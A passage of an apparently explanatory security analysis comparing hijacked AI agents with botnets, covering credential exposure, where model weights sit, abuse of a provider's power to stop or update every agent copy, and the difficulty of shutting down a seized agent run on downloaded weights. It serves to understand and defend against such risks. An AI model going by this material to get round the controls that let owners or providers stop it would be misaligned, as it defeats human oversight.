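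A commercial model also normally runs on its provider's computers, so an adversary who takes over a customer's machine gets the agent's files and passwords but not the model's weights. The reports on Moltbook, Cursor and OpenCode mention no theft of weights. However, those attackers and researchers got into systems other than the hardware that holds the weights, so the incidents are weak evidence of how well providers protect it.

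A seized agent may be more valuable to an adversary than a bot. Torpig had to wait for its victims to type or save a password, whereas an agent's owner gives it the passwords it needs for its work. The agent may also keep a record of past tasks and conversations. After a takeover, the owner would have to change every password the agent could use, as with Glassworm.

The provider's control over its customers' agents is also a risk. If a provider can stop or update every copy at once, someone who gains access to the provider's systems might be able to do the same, much as the FBI used keys from the computers of Qakbot's administrators. Requiring several people to approve each update and keeping the signing keys off the servers that distribute it should make this harder.

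Agents that run on downloaded models avoid this dependence, but an intruder can copy the weights from the owner's machine. If someone else takes control of an agent, no provider can cut it off by cancelling a key. Only the owner, or whoever controls the machine or its internet connection, can then stop it.
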